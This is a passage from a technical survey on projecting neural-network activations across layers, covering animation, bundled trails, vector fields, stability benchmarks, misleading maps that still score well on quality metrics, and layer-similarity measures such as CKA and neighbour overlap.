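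An animation moves each point from its place at one layer to its place at the next. Rauber and colleagues decided against it because viewers struggle to track many coloured points over many frames. They cite *Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization* (2008), in which Robertson, Fernandez and colleagues tested how well people find trends in national statistics. Each country was a bubble that moved as the years passed. Eighteen people explored the data themselves, and another 18 watched a presenter.

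People exploring the data took 83 seconds per question with the animation, 55 with all the trails in one plot, and 46 with a grid that gave each country its own small plot. They also made fewer errors with the grid than with the animation. When a presenter showed the data, the animation was fastest, at 16 seconds, compared with 28 for the trails and 25 for the grid, partly because nobody could replay it. Participants enjoyed the animation most, but many said they lost track of moving points.

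The largest test had 80 countries, and Robertson and colleagues judged informally that none of the three displays worked beyond about 200 points. A map of 2000 images has ten times that many. But four layers involve only three movements, so the objection about many frames applies more to training epochs than to layers.

Each plot in the grid showed one country over all years, so the equivalent for a network would be one small plot per image across all layers. The grid's success therefore doesn't show that side-by-side layers are better than animation. Robertson and colleagues mention an earlier study in which each panel showed one moment, which is closer to one map per layer, and participants in that study were faster and more accurate with animation. *Animation, small multiples, and the effect of mental map preservation*, by Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud, tested diagrams of changing networks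 of nodes and links. Participants were faster with small multiples than with animation on all five tasks, but made more errors on the two that asked them to identify nodes or links added at the same time.

*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* notes this lack of consensus and uses animation for different reasons. Its projection turns continuously, so there is no natural set of still pictures, and a viewer who drags an axis needs to see the points respond. Much of the motion comes from the projection turning while the activation vectors stay the same.

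Some evidence suggests that people follow this kind of motion well. In *Comparative Evaluation of Animated Scatter Plot Transitions* (2024), Rodrigues, Dennig and colleagues asked 170 people to follow one dot among about 400 while a plot changed from one pair of variables to another. People located the dot more accurately with two kinds of rotation than when the dots moved in straight lines or bundles. The type of animation made no significant difference when people followed whole clusters.

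One possible reason is that straight movement crowds the points together midway. Suppose the old and new horizontal positions, $a$ and $b$, are uncorrelated and equally spread. Halfway through a straight movement, each point is at $(a+b)/2$, and the cloud is only 71% as wide as at the start. Halfway through a rotation, each point is at $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the cloud keeps its full width. But the same rotation would work badly between aligned maps of two layers, because a point at $a$ in both maps would swing out to $1.41a$ and back.

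Straight movement keeps that point still, but if two clusters swap places, they pass through each other and the viewer sees them merge, though they don't merge in any layer. *RouteFlow* (2025) moves points in groups along planned routes. In a study with 15 people, it was better than two other animation methods for seeing the overall trend and finding local hotspots, though one participant preferred a rival method that spread the points out more.

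None of these experiments tested maps of a network's layers. The papers that propose bundled trails, vector fields and the Grand Tour for showing movement across layers don't report controlled user tests either.

### Trails and bundles

A trail shows an input's whole path in one still picture, but a plain line doesn't show which way the input moved. Varying the line's brightness with depth, as Rauber and colleagues did, shows the direction, but where a path doubles back, one part of the line can still cover another.

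Two trails can cross even if their inputs were never close together at the same layer. Suppose input A lies at (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4) at layers 1 to 3, and input B lies at (2, 2), (4, 0) and (6, 0). The trails touch at (2, 2), but A is there at layer 2 and B at layer 1, and they are at least 2.8 apart at every layer. Likewise, a line from the 5s to the 8s may pass through the cluster of 3s. Only the ends of each line segment are data, so this isn't evidence that the network ever treated the image as a 3.

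With 2000 images and four layers, 6000 such segments cover the map. **Bundling** reduces the clutter by bending similar trails towards each other until they share a stretch. Rodrigues and colleagues used a simple version for animation. It groups the points that go from the same starting cluster to the same final cluster, marks control points on the line between the two cluster centres, and bends each path towards them. Rauber and colleagues used a faster algorithm that lets the viewer adjust how strongly trails merge.

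Bundling can make it unclear which inputs went where. Suppose 100 inputs move from cluster A to cluster C and another 100 from B to D, and the two streams share a bundle in the middle. The picture would look the same if half of each group had gone to each destination. Colouring by class resolves this only if the streams belong to different classes.

Bundling can also make the data look tidier than they are, because the algorithm pulls trails together. Rauber and colleagues' finding that MNIST clusters become more compact is based partly on a tight bright area in the bundled picture. The unbundled maps beside that picture are a better place to check the finding.

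Bundled trails that follow MNIST images across training epochs fan out from a dark centre into bright, separate classes. On a web page about the method, Rauber and colleagues infer from the trails of the 4s that the network needs more training on that digit. The similar picture in their paper comes from a convolutional network that classifies 99.62% of test images correctly, which leaves 38 errors in 10,000 images across all ten digits. Training that network on more 4s could hardly improve it. Counting the errors for each digit would be a better guide to which digits need more training.

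### One arrow for each place on the map

Cantareira and colleagues summarise the trails as a **vector field**, which gives every place on the map one arrow, like the wind on a weather chart. They look for the field $X$ that minimises

$$E = \lambda_L\lVert \Delta X\rVert^2 + \frac{1-\lambda_L}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int \big\lVert X(\alpha_i(t)) - \alpha_i'(t)\big\rVert^2\,dt$$

$\alpha_i(t)$ is the position of input $i$ on its trail, $\alpha_i'(t)$ is its velocity, and $N$ is the number of trails. The first term favours a smooth field by using the Laplace operator $\Delta$, which measures how much an arrow differs from the average of those around it. The second term measures the mismatch between each trail's velocity and the arrows along its path. The weight $\lambda_L$ balances the two terms and is separate from the alignment weight λ.

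Suppose three trails cross one spot at speed 1, two moving right and one moving left. If we ignore smoothness, the best arrow is their average, 1/3 to the right. Each rightward trail then has an error of (1 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.44, and the leftward trail has an error of (−1 − 1/3)² ≈ 1.78. Sorting the trails by error can therefore find inputs that move against the flow.

Cantareira and colleagues demonstrated this across epochs, on the last hidden layer of a small MNIST classifier. One image of a 7 with a large error lay in the middle of the map before training, moved to the 2s after one epoch, to the 1s after three, and to the 7s after 20. The calculation works the same way for layers.

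An input can also have a large error because it moves far in the usual direction. In the example, an input that moved right at speed 3 would have an error of about 7.1 relative to the same arrow, which is four times the error of the leftward trail. An analyst who wants to find only inputs that move the wrong way should also compare directions.

The arrows can also hide movement. If equal numbers of inputs move left and right, the average is zero, and the area looks the same as one where nothing moves. The field also combines all layers, so if every input moves right between layers 1 and 2 and back between layers 2 and 3, the arrows cancel even though the inputs moved together. Cantareira and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest arrows do not always mark the areas with the most movement, and suggest using several fields. One field for each pair of adjacent layers would show the reversal.

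They also draw streamlines, curves that follow the arrows, behind the map of a single layer. This shows how the groups got there without drawing every earlier position. They then bundle the trails along these streamlines. The bundles are easier to read, but a trail pulled towards the average flow may look more ordinary than it was.

### Six layers of MobileNetV2

The main test of vector fields on layers used MobileNetV2, an image classifier with more than 150 layers. Cantareira and colleagues took a version trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and trained a new final layer to recognise ten randomly chosen classes, such as pandas, puffins and ice cream. They passed 1000 images through the network and kept six sets of activations. Most came from merging layers, which add the output of a block of layers to its input. They used the last merging layer from every two blocks and the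 final pooling layer, which averages over image positions. They drew the maps with aligned UMAP.

On the first maps, the points stayed crowded in the middle. They slowly separated into classes and then spread outwards on the last two maps. The field was weak in the middle, where points moved in all directions, and stronger further out. The flow was strongest towards the lower left. Two pairs of classes on the right had not fully separated by the last layer.

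The classes separate, as expected in a trained classifier. The outward spread is weaker evidence because the size of a UMAP map is unreliable.

The plot became cluttered again when Cantareira and colleagues drew the trails. The early layers had left all the points in the centre, so thousands of short segments overlapped there. The researchers suggest drawing two pictures, one for the separation in the centre and another for the later expansion. This would also prevent the long outward lines from covering the early changes.

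### Making nearby arrows agree

Trails are easier to read when neighbouring ones point the same way. Poličar and Zupan (2024), in *Uncovering Temporal Patterns in Visualizations of High-Dimensional Data*, move the points themselves to achieve this. They put the points from all times on one t-SNE map, join consecutive points with arrows, and add a **directional coherence loss** to the t-SNE cost:

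$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCL}} = \frac{1}{\binom{|E|}{2}}\sum_{e\neq f} w_{ef}\,(1 - u_e\cdot u_f)^2$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of arrows, $u_e$ is arrow $e$ scaled to length 1, and the weight $w_{ef}$ shrinks as the distance between two arrows grows. Before weighting, a pair of arrows adds 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles, and 4 if they point in opposite directions. A second term can make the arrows shorter.

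The loss can reveal real structure when the arrows contain true information. For six artificial clusters arranged in a cycle, it reduced arrow crossings from 158,541 to 44,121 and raised the correlation between distances on the map and distances in the data from 0.34 to 0.76. But for photographs of 20 objects taken from all sides, where each object should form its own ring, weighting the loss too heavily destroyed the rings.

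Poličar and Zupan also joined points at random, which made the arrows meaningless. Ordinary t-SNE had correctly drawn one of these data sets as a ring. A loss weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶, within the range of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ that they recommend for most data, broke the ring, although their three measures of accuracy hardly changed. They advise using the method only where one can assume a meaningful order in time, and comparing the result with ordinary t-SNE.

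Layers have an order, but the loss also assumes that inputs close together on the map move in the same direction. When a layer separates two mixed classes, neighbours have to move apart. The loss penalises this, so it could hide the change an analyst most wants to see.

Like any pooled t-SNE map, the method also needs activation vectors that are comparable across layers. The computation it requires grows with the number of pairs of arrows. Following 2000 images through four layers gives 6000 arrows, which form about 18 million pairs. Poličar and Zupan put the practical limit at several thousand points, and they did not test the method on network layers.

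### Showing projection errors in LayerFlow

*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) shows the maps' errors alongside the movement. It follows a word such as "cell" in many sentences through the layers of BERT, an older language model. It places the maps side by side and joins each occurrence of the word to the same occurrence on the next map. Bundling the lines between maps can suggest connections that do not exist, so *LayerFlow* uses a Sankey diagram, in which ribbons join the clusters of one map to those of the next. Occurrences that leave their group appear as separate lines.

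Ribbons from clusters at the same height would overlap, so the program can shift clusters up or down. This distorts the distances between clusters, which matters on a PCA map but hardly matters on a UMAP map.

Several optional overlays help reveal projection errors. The program can outline clusters computed from the full vectors, draw lines to each point's true nearest neighbours, and show tables of distances before and after projection. It can also colour each ribbon by an error score. For each point, the score compares its cluster in the full space with an equally large group of nearby points on the map. If a cluster has ten members and the group on the map contains only seven of them, the share of missing members is 30%.

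A warning colour does not always mean that the map is wrong. For "cell", an aligned UMAP map kept biological cells, prison cells and political cells apart but close together, and the clustering algorithm treated them as one cluster, which worsened the scores. For "post", the vectors in the early layers were so similar that the algorithm put nearly all of them in one group. In this case, the lines to true nearest neighbours confirmed that the map had placed many points in the wrong cluster. The linguist who tried the program concluded that judging a map requires several kinds of evidence.

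Sevastjanova and colleagues collected feedback from this linguist and three visualisation specialists, but did not run a controlled comparison. The experts preferred the ribbons to plain lines and found the error scores hard to interpret. The examples had at most about 150 points per layer, and more points would make both the ribbons and the distance tables harder to read.

LayerFlow's error displays cover each layer separately. If the maps of two layers are accurate but differ by an arbitrary rotation, the ribbons between them show false movement without any warning colour.

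## Which methods are most stable, and what do they give up?

Much of the evidence for consistent projections comes from papers that introduce a method and show it on a few examples. In 2020, Vernier and colleagues instead benchmarked nine methods using the same ten datasets and twelve metrics. They ran PCA, t-SNE and UMAP in two ways, separately for every time step and once on all steps pooled. They also tested dynamic t-SNE, which penalises movement between steps, and two kinds of autoencoder.

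An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. If that layer has two neurons, their outputs can serve as map coordinates. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to the middle layer during training, which tends to place similar inputs near each other. Both train on all time steps together and then apply the same function to each one, so they are also pooled methods.

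The datasets follow between 80 and 2000 items over 10 to 108 steps. They include football players over the rounds of a championship, drawings in progress, arrays being sorted by algorithms, and the ten tightening clusters from the dynamic t-SNE paper. Two datasets come from neural networks, but neither follows inputs from layer to layer. One follows 1000 photographs through 30 epochs of training, using the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the other, each point is a whole network, with its weights as coordinates.

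### Scoring a single map

Eight of the twelve metrics measure spatial quality, which is how well each map represents the data from its own step. Neighbourhood preservation is the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the data that are also among its $k$ nearest on the map. Neighbourhood hit, used earlier for the MNIST classifier, counts neighbours on the map that belong to the point's own class.

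Trustworthiness and continuity also take account of how serious each error is. Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, define trustworthiness as the extent to which neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data, and continuity as the reverse. For $N$ points, trustworthiness is

$$1 - \frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in U_i}(r_{ij}-k)$$

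where $U_i$ contains the false neighbours of point $i$, those among its $k$ nearest on the map but not in the data, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among $i$'s neighbours in the data. With $k = 20$, a false neighbour that is really the 21st nearest adds 1 to the sum, and one that is really the 500th adds 480. Continuity uses the same formula for lost neighbours, with their ranks on the map. (The benchmark paper prints the two ranks the wrong way round. That would push every score to 1 or above, and the reported scores are all below 1, so the slip is probably only in the text.)

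These metrics have different chance levels. If we shuffled the points of a map at random, trustworthiness would be about 0.5 and neighbourhood preservation about 0.1, averaged over the neighbourhood sizes in the benchmark (1% to 20% of the points). A trustworthiness of 0.8 is therefore only about 0.3 above chance.

The other four spatial metrics compare distances. With $d_{ij}$ for the distance between two points in the data and $\bar d_{ij}$ for their distance on the map, normalised stress is

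$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}(d_{ij}-\bar d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}^2}$$

and lower is better. The remaining three are correlations between the two sets of distances. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same for ranks, and Kendall correlation is the share of comparisons that come out in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

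Stress has a weakness that Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024) point out: it changes when someone merely stretches or shrinks the plot. A map that reproduces every distance exactly has a stress of 0, but the same map at double size has a stress of 1. Vernier and colleagues avoid this by standardising both sets of distances to mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of squares of $n$ standardised values is $n$, and the sum of their products is $n$ times the Pearson correlation $r$, so stress becomes

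$$\frac{n + n - 2nr}{n} = 2(1-r)$$

The published averages fit this formula to within rounding, so stress only repeats what the Pearson correlation already gives.

### Scoring movement

The last four metrics measure stability. Vernier and colleagues found no existing metric for it in the literature, so they adapted the distance metrics. For each item $i$ and each pair of consecutive steps, they compare how far its data vector moves with how far its point moves on the map:

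$$\delta_i^t = \lVert x_i[t]-x_i[t+1]\rVert, \qquad \bar\delta_i^t = \lVert y_i[t]-y_i[t+1]\rVert$$

Ideally $\bar\delta$ would be proportional to $\delta$. Since this is as hard to achieve as preserving all distances, they also consider the weaker requirement that a larger movement in the data should give a larger movement on the map. They compute the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations between $\delta$ and $\bar\delta$ over all items and steps, and the temporal stress

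$$\frac{\sum_{i,t}(\delta_i^t-\bar\delta_i^t)^2}{\sum_{i,t}(\delta_i^t)^2}$$

after standardising both. Temporal stress therefore also equals $2(1-r)$.

For example, suppose three inputs A, B and C move by 1, 2 and 6 units in the data. Three different maps might show these movements:

| Map | Movement of A, B, C on the map | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Temporal stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
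| Order reversed | 4, 3, 1 | −0.99 | −1 | −1 | 3.98 |
| Order kept, sizes distorted | 1, 5, 6 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 10 units added to every movement | 11, 12, 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On the reversed map, the input that changed least seems to have changed most. This can happen if t-SNE moves A's cluster arbitrarily while C moves mainly in a direction that the map doesn't show. All three pairs of movements are in the wrong order, so the rank correlations reach their minimum.

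The last map gets perfect scores although most of its movement is false. Correlation doesn't change if the map adds the same amount to every movement or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Direction doesn't affect the score either, because $\bar\delta$ is only a length. If an image of a 4 moves towards the 9s in the data and the map sends it towards the 3s, the score is the same as if the map had sent it equally far towards the 9s. The metrics can't be computed for the simplest test of false movement, the hundred identical copies described earlier, because every $\delta$ is zero and correlation is undefined when one of the variables is constant.

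### The 2020 results

These are the averages over all ten datasets for some of the metrics. "Distances" and "movement" are Pearson correlations.

| Method | Neighbourhood preservation | Trustworthiness | Distances | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled PCA | 0.485 | 0.904 | 0.778 | 0.586 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.493 | 0.895 | 0.760 | 0.549 |
| Autoencoder | 0.497 | 0.907 | 0.740 | 0.486 |
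| Pooled t-SNE | 0.432 | 0.816 | 0.660 | 0.329 |
| Separate PCA | 0.493 | 0.917 | 0.784 | 0.312 |
| Pooled UMAP | 0.387 | 0.771 | 0.610 | 0.264 |
| Dynamic t-SNE | 0.408 | 0.808 | 0.609 | 0.184 |
| Separate UMAP | 0.542 | 0.907 | 0.497 | 0.119 |
| Separate t-SNE | 0.573 | 0.921 | 0.477 | 0.020 |

Separate t-SNE runs kept neighbourhoods best, but how far a point moved on the map was almost unrelated to how far its data moved. Vernier and colleagues found this on every dataset and attribute it to random starting positions. Their benchmark predates scikit-learn's switch to starting t-SNE from PCA by default, so separate runs with today's default settings may be somewhat more stable.

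PCA loses little when pooled. Neighbourhood preservation falls from 0.493 to 0.485 and the distance correlation from 0.784 to 0.778, while the movement correlation rises from 0.312 to 0.586. The axes stay fixed, so they can't flip or swap between steps. Pooling lowers t-SNE's neighbourhood preservation much more, from 0.573 to 0.432, and UMAP's falls even further. Vernier and colleagues also describe both pooled methods as poor at preserving distances, but in their averages both preserve them better than in separate runs (0.660 compared with 0.477 for t-SNE).

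Vernier and colleagues conclude that pooled PCA and the autoencoders best balance spatial quality and stability, which they say generally compete. The averages support a narrower tradeoff. Across the nine methods, the movement correlation rises with the distance correlation (r ≈ 0.89) and is only weakly and negatively correlated with neighbourhood preservation (r ≈ −0.20). A user who cares about large distances therefore gives up little by choosing a stable method, but one who needs the closest neighbours may have to accept less stability. However, nine averages are a small sample.

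The comparison also favours the autoencoders somewhat, because Vernier and colleagues chose the number of layers and neurons and the length of training that worked best for each dataset, but ran PCA and t-SNE with default settings. They describe this tuning as the main practical drawback of autoencoders compared with PCA.

Small movements alone don't show that a method is stable, because they may not match the movements in the data. On the football data, pooled t-SNE was among the methods whose points moved least, but their movements matched those in the data very poorly. It would have looked like one of the better methods if judged only by plots of the trails.

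Stability differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. All nine methods were unstable on an artificial dataset of three clusters that repeatedly approach, mix and drift apart. The number of points, steps or dimensions in a dataset did not predict the stability of its maps. Of the six properties that Vernier and colleagues tested, the number of classes correlated most strongly with stability, at only 0.28. They suggest that predicting stability would require describing how the data change, not just their size and shape.

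### Why did dynamic t-SNE do worse than expected?

Rauber and colleagues had judged dynamic t-SNE only by eye. In the benchmark it was more stable than separate t-SNE runs but less stable than pooled t-SNE. It was slightly worse than both at preserving neighbourhoods, according to Vernier and colleagues' averages, although they write that it fell between the two on every metric.

They trace part of the problem to the optimisation. Dynamic t-SNE showed none of the structure in the sorting data or in the internal tables of programs learning to drive a car up a hill, and it produced no sensible movement on either. They also found it very sensitive to its settings. Failures like these lower its average over ten datasets, so the low score partly reflects how hard the method is to run.

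Rauber and colleagues intended dynamic t-SNE to keep the map still during a rigid rotation, but the stability metrics also lower its score for doing so. The benchmark is strong evidence that dynamic t-SNE needs careful tuning, but weaker evidence that the movements in its maps are false.

### The 2021 follow-up

In *Guided Stable Dynamic Projections*, Vernier and colleagues repeated the benchmark with four more methods. Two were versions of t-SNE and UMAP that start each map from the previous one. They also tested two methods of their own, LD-tSNE, which steers points with fixed landmarks, and PCD-tSNE, which pulls points towards their pooled PCA positions.

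PCD-tSNE preserved distances best of all 13 methods and was the third most stable, with a stability score comparable to those of pooled PCA and the autoencoders. Only the separate runs and the runs that continued from the previous map preserved neighbourhoods better, and both scored very poorly on stability. These measurements support the earlier doubts about chained starts, which evidently don't make movement on the map follow the data.

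The variational autoencoder came closest, doing about as well on average but varying more between datasets. It was weakest on the mixing clusters, the network weights and a set of clothing pictures that gradually lose their noise. LD-tSNE ranked in the top half for distances, neighbourhoods and stability, but below the best methods on each. Vernier and colleagues recommend it mainly because users can place landmarks by hand. Both of their methods did far better than dynamic t-SNE.

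As expected, PCD-tSNE is stable on these metrics, because it pulls every point towards a fixed linear map of the data, and such a map had already scored highest for movement in 2020. It also kept more neighbours than pooled PCA, which is a more informative result. On some datasets, an intermediate weight even scored better than both extremes, which are the pooled PCA map and t-SNE continued from step to step.

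### Stability under small changes to the data

In a study published in November 2026, Hasan and colleagues examine how reliable a map is when the data change only slightly. They repeatedly alter a dataset by subsampling it, adding noise or adding outliers, then project each altered version and score the resulting map against that version. They plot the scores against the strength of the change to show how quickly a method's maps get worse.

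Hasan and colleagues found that t-SNE can score well on the original data and still be so sensitive to such changes that clusters and paths on the map become unstable. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to match all pairwise distances, sometimes even preserved structure better after a change. When comparing layers, this kind of test could help identify a map whose quality depends on a few unusual inputs. But the scores compare each map only with its own data. If two clusters swap places between two equally good maps, both maps get the same score, so the test can miss movement that would mislead someone comparing layers.

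### Do the rankings hold for layers?

The four most stable methods in the 2020 benchmark each fit a single map to all steps together, so they cannot map layers of different widths. LD-tSNE and PCD-tSNE cannot either. Among the benchmark's methods that can, separate PCA was the most stable, with a movement correlation of 0.31. Joint t-SNE, AlignedUMAP and separate maps with Procrustes alignment also work with layers of different widths, but neither benchmark tested them.

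The stability metrics themselves do not work for such layers either, because $\delta$ is undefined when an input's two vectors differ in length.

In an ordinary classifier, the problem remains even when layers have equal widths. Suppose two inputs have the activation vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0) at one layer, and (0, 3) and (0, 1) at the next. The inputs are 2 units apart at both layers, so their relation has not changed. But $\delta$ is 4.24 for the first input and 1.41 for the second. A map that correctly leaves both points in place gets no credit, while one that moves them by 4.24 and 1.41 gets a perfect correlation. Merely renumbering the second layer's neurons could also turn its vectors into (3, 0) and (1, 0), and both values of $\delta$ would drop to zero.

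In a transformer's residual stream, $\delta$ is well defined and equals the length of what the layers between two positions have added. The metrics are more useful there, especially for an analyst who wants the map to show rotations. But a few enormous vectors can dominate them. Suppose one token in 100 moves much farther than the rest, by 50 times the typical spread, both in the data and on the map. The Pearson correlation would be about 0.96 even if the other 99 tokens' movements on the map were unrelated to their movements in the data. The Spearman correlation would be only about 0.03, so both are worth reporting. Vectors also often lengthen with depth, so computing the correlations separately for each pair of adjacent layers is safer. Otherwise a map can score well by showing more movement in late layers than in early ones, without getting any individual layer right.

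A stability metric for layers in general would have to use distances or neighbours among the inputs. The consistency measure in the Joint t-SNE paper partly does this, but it covers only the neighbourhoods that stay similar between two layers, so it doesn't measure whether a map shows real changes correctly.

### Good scores for misleading maps

Even a map with high spatial quality can show patterns that are not in the data. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025), in *Necessary but not Sufficient*, showed this with maps designed to score well and mislead. They trained one neural network to predict the quality score a point would get at each position on an existing map. A second network learned to place the points, copying the original map for ten epochs and then moving the points to where the predicted score was higher. The results often looked broken, with points piled up at the edges. Machado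 and colleagues then relaxed the layout for five steps as if springs connected neighbouring points, which made the maps look more natural.

They did this for six datasets, four projection methods, five choices of target metric and four neighbourhood sizes, which gave 480 experiments, and computed 17 metrics each time. For a t-SNE map of MNIST, with trustworthiness as the target, the scores before the springs were:

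| Metric | Original map | Manipulated map |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.951 | 0.935 |
| Continuity | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.711 | 0.725 |
| Share of true neighbours | 0.444 | 0.338 |
| Neighbourhood hit | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Points closer to their own class's centre than to any other | 0.804 | 0.515 |

No one would suspect manipulation from the first three scores. After the spring step, another manipulated map of MNIST showed a ring, and a third looked like a dumbbell, although neither shape appears in the original maps. The manipulation did not succeed on a small collection of emails labelled as spam or not, where nearly all the scores fell. Machado and colleagues suspect that one of their networks was too large for data with only 57 dimensions.

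The original maps are projections too, so they are an imperfect standard for which shapes are real. Some of the manipulated maps also preserved neighbours better than the originals did. For an Isomap projection of MNIST, trustworthiness rose from 0.763 to 0.910 after manipulation. More of the neighbours on the new map were probably true neighbours, but that doesn't show whether a visible ring or gap is real.

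In his thesis, *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, Machado dos Reis (2026) compares quality metrics to summary statistics. Two datasets can have the same mean and correlation and still look completely different when plotted. Low scores are a good reason to reject a map, but a pattern on it may be false even when the scores are high. He found no single metric that reliably detected the manipulated maps. Neighbour-based metrics tended to rise and fall together, and raising them often made the distance metrics worse, so it is harder for a misleading map to score well on both kinds.

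These experiments tested single maps and did not include stability metrics, but a sequence of maps can have the same fault. A shared start or an alignment penalty can carry a false gap from layer to layer, making it look stable. Machado and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary use would produce a misleading map with high scores, but they warn that t-SNE could get stuck in such a map if it started from one. Tuning can add to the risk. Vernier and colleagues suggest choosing PCD-tSNE's weight automatically by searching for the best scores. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad settings, but the scores are then no longer independent evidence of the chosen maps' quality.

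## How can one test whether a visible change is in the activations?

A map with good quality scores can still mislead, so an analyst who sees a cluster split between two layers should check whether the activation vectors also split. Three common measures compare layers using each layer's table of distances between inputs, or something close to it.

### Three measures for layers of any width

**Distance-matrix correlation**, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis, is the ordinary correlation between two layers' pairwise distances. With 2000 images, each layer has 1,999,000 distances. They aren't independent, because each image is in 1999 pairs, so the p-value that standard software reports for this correlation is far too small.

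**Neighbour overlap** is the average share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the other:

$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)\big|$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to input $i$ at layer A.

**Linear CKA** (centred kernel alignment) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables of activations at two layers, with one row per input, after subtracting each neuron's mean. Then

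$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons of one layer vary together with neurons of the other. It also equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's inner product at one layer times its inner product at the other, so CKA compares tables of similarities just as the first measure compares tables of distances.

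All three measures ignore a rigid rotation, a change of scale and a shift that all inputs share. They differ in what else they ignore, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, work out:

| Measure | Further changes that it ignores | Average score for unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Adding the same amount to every distance | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap | Anything that leaves each input's $k$ nearest neighbours the same | $k/(n-1)$ |
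| Linear CKA | None | Above 0, and higher with few inputs |

### Five inputs

Suppose layer 1 has one neuron and layer 2 has two. With $k=2$, the neighbours of five inputs are:

| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Nearest two at layer 1 | Nearest two at layer 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (0, 0) | B, C | B, C | 2 |
| B | 1 | (0, 1) | A, C | A, C | 2 |
| C | 3 | (5, 0) | A, B | D, E | 0 |
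| D | 7 | (6, 0) | C, E | C, E | 2 |
| E | 8 | (6, 2) | C, D | C, D | 2 |

Eight of the ten neighbours stay the same, so the overlap is 0.8, compared with 2/4 = 0.5 expected by chance. The last column is more useful than the average because it shows that C is the input that changed sides. A map on which C crosses from one group to the other therefore shows C's change correctly.

For the same two layers, the distance correlation is 0.68 and linear CKA is 0.83. The two measures are not on a common scale, so the higher CKA value does not indicate less change.

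Two of the measures, like t-SNE, do not detect the loss of separation between clusters when 100 is added to every squared distance, as in the earlier example. The correlation between the squared distances before and after is exactly 1, and every input keeps the same neighbours. Linear CKA falls, but only to about 0.88 for 2000 points in two equal clusters. The simplest check is the ratio of the distance between clusters to the distance within them, which drops from 3 to 1.04.

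### When the measures disagree

A CKA of 1 implies that every input has the same neighbours at both layers, but a value even slightly below 1 implies almost nothing about neighbours. For example, suppose 2000 inputs form ten tight clusters, with 90% of the variance between the clusters and the rest spread over 100 directions within them. If the next layer keeps the clusters in place but randomly rearranges the members of each, CKA is about 0.999, while the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours is about 10/199, or 0.05. A map that shows ten stationary clusters with a lot of movement inside them would be accurate, though someone who relied on CKA alone would dismiss the movement as false.

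A milder version of this occurs in trained models. In *ChronoSSM*, Schoen, Bhagoji and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models with and without letting the timing of events influence the main network, then compared the two layer by layer on the same inputs. For hospital records, CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer and ended at 0.969, while two neighbour-based measures fell to between about 0.34 and 0.36 at the last layer. Schoen and colleagues infer that the timing signal changed local neighbourhoods much more than the overall geometry. This is reasonable, but hospital records repeat the same kinds of event many times, and a tiny change among nearly identical vectors can replace most of the neighbours. Measuring the neighbour overlap between two models trained in the same way from different random starts would show how much of the drop is ordinary variation.

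Measures can also agree about where a network changes most. In *TGO-II*, Kapil and Upla (2026) compared adjacent layers of an image transformer on 1000 photographs, using CKA and SVCCA, which measures correlations between the layers' main directions. Both scores were lowest between layers 4 and 5 and high from layer 6 to layer 12. A map that rearranged most between layers 4 and 5 would fit this result. But both measures favour directions with large variance, so their agreement supports the map less than a matching drop in neighbour overlap would.

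A current dispute over whether image and language models become more alike as they grow shows how much the details of a comparison matter. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calibrated each similarity score against the scores that remain after shuffling which image belongs to which caption. The upward trend in CKA largely disappeared, but the trend in neighbour overlap remained. They concluded that models come to share neighbourhoods but not overall geometry.

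Shi and colleagues reply that the calibration itself can remove the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues take the highest score over all pairs of layers, and CKA's chance level is higher for layers whose variance is spread over more directions. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layers were fixed in advance, calibration did not change the trend's sign. A comparison of layers within one network can avoid the problem by using pairs chosen before any scores are computed, such as all adjacent pairs.

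Neighbour overlap often falls when a study uses more inputs, because a fixed $k$ then covers a smaller share of the data. With $k=10$, the measure covers the nearest 5% of 200 images but only the nearest 0.5% of 2000. Scores from samples of different sizes are easier to compare if $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

### What is wrong with CKA?

The most frequent criticism is that CKA depends mainly on a few directions. If $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are proportional to the variances along the two layers' PCA directions, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the inputs' scores on those directions, scaled to length 1, then

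$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

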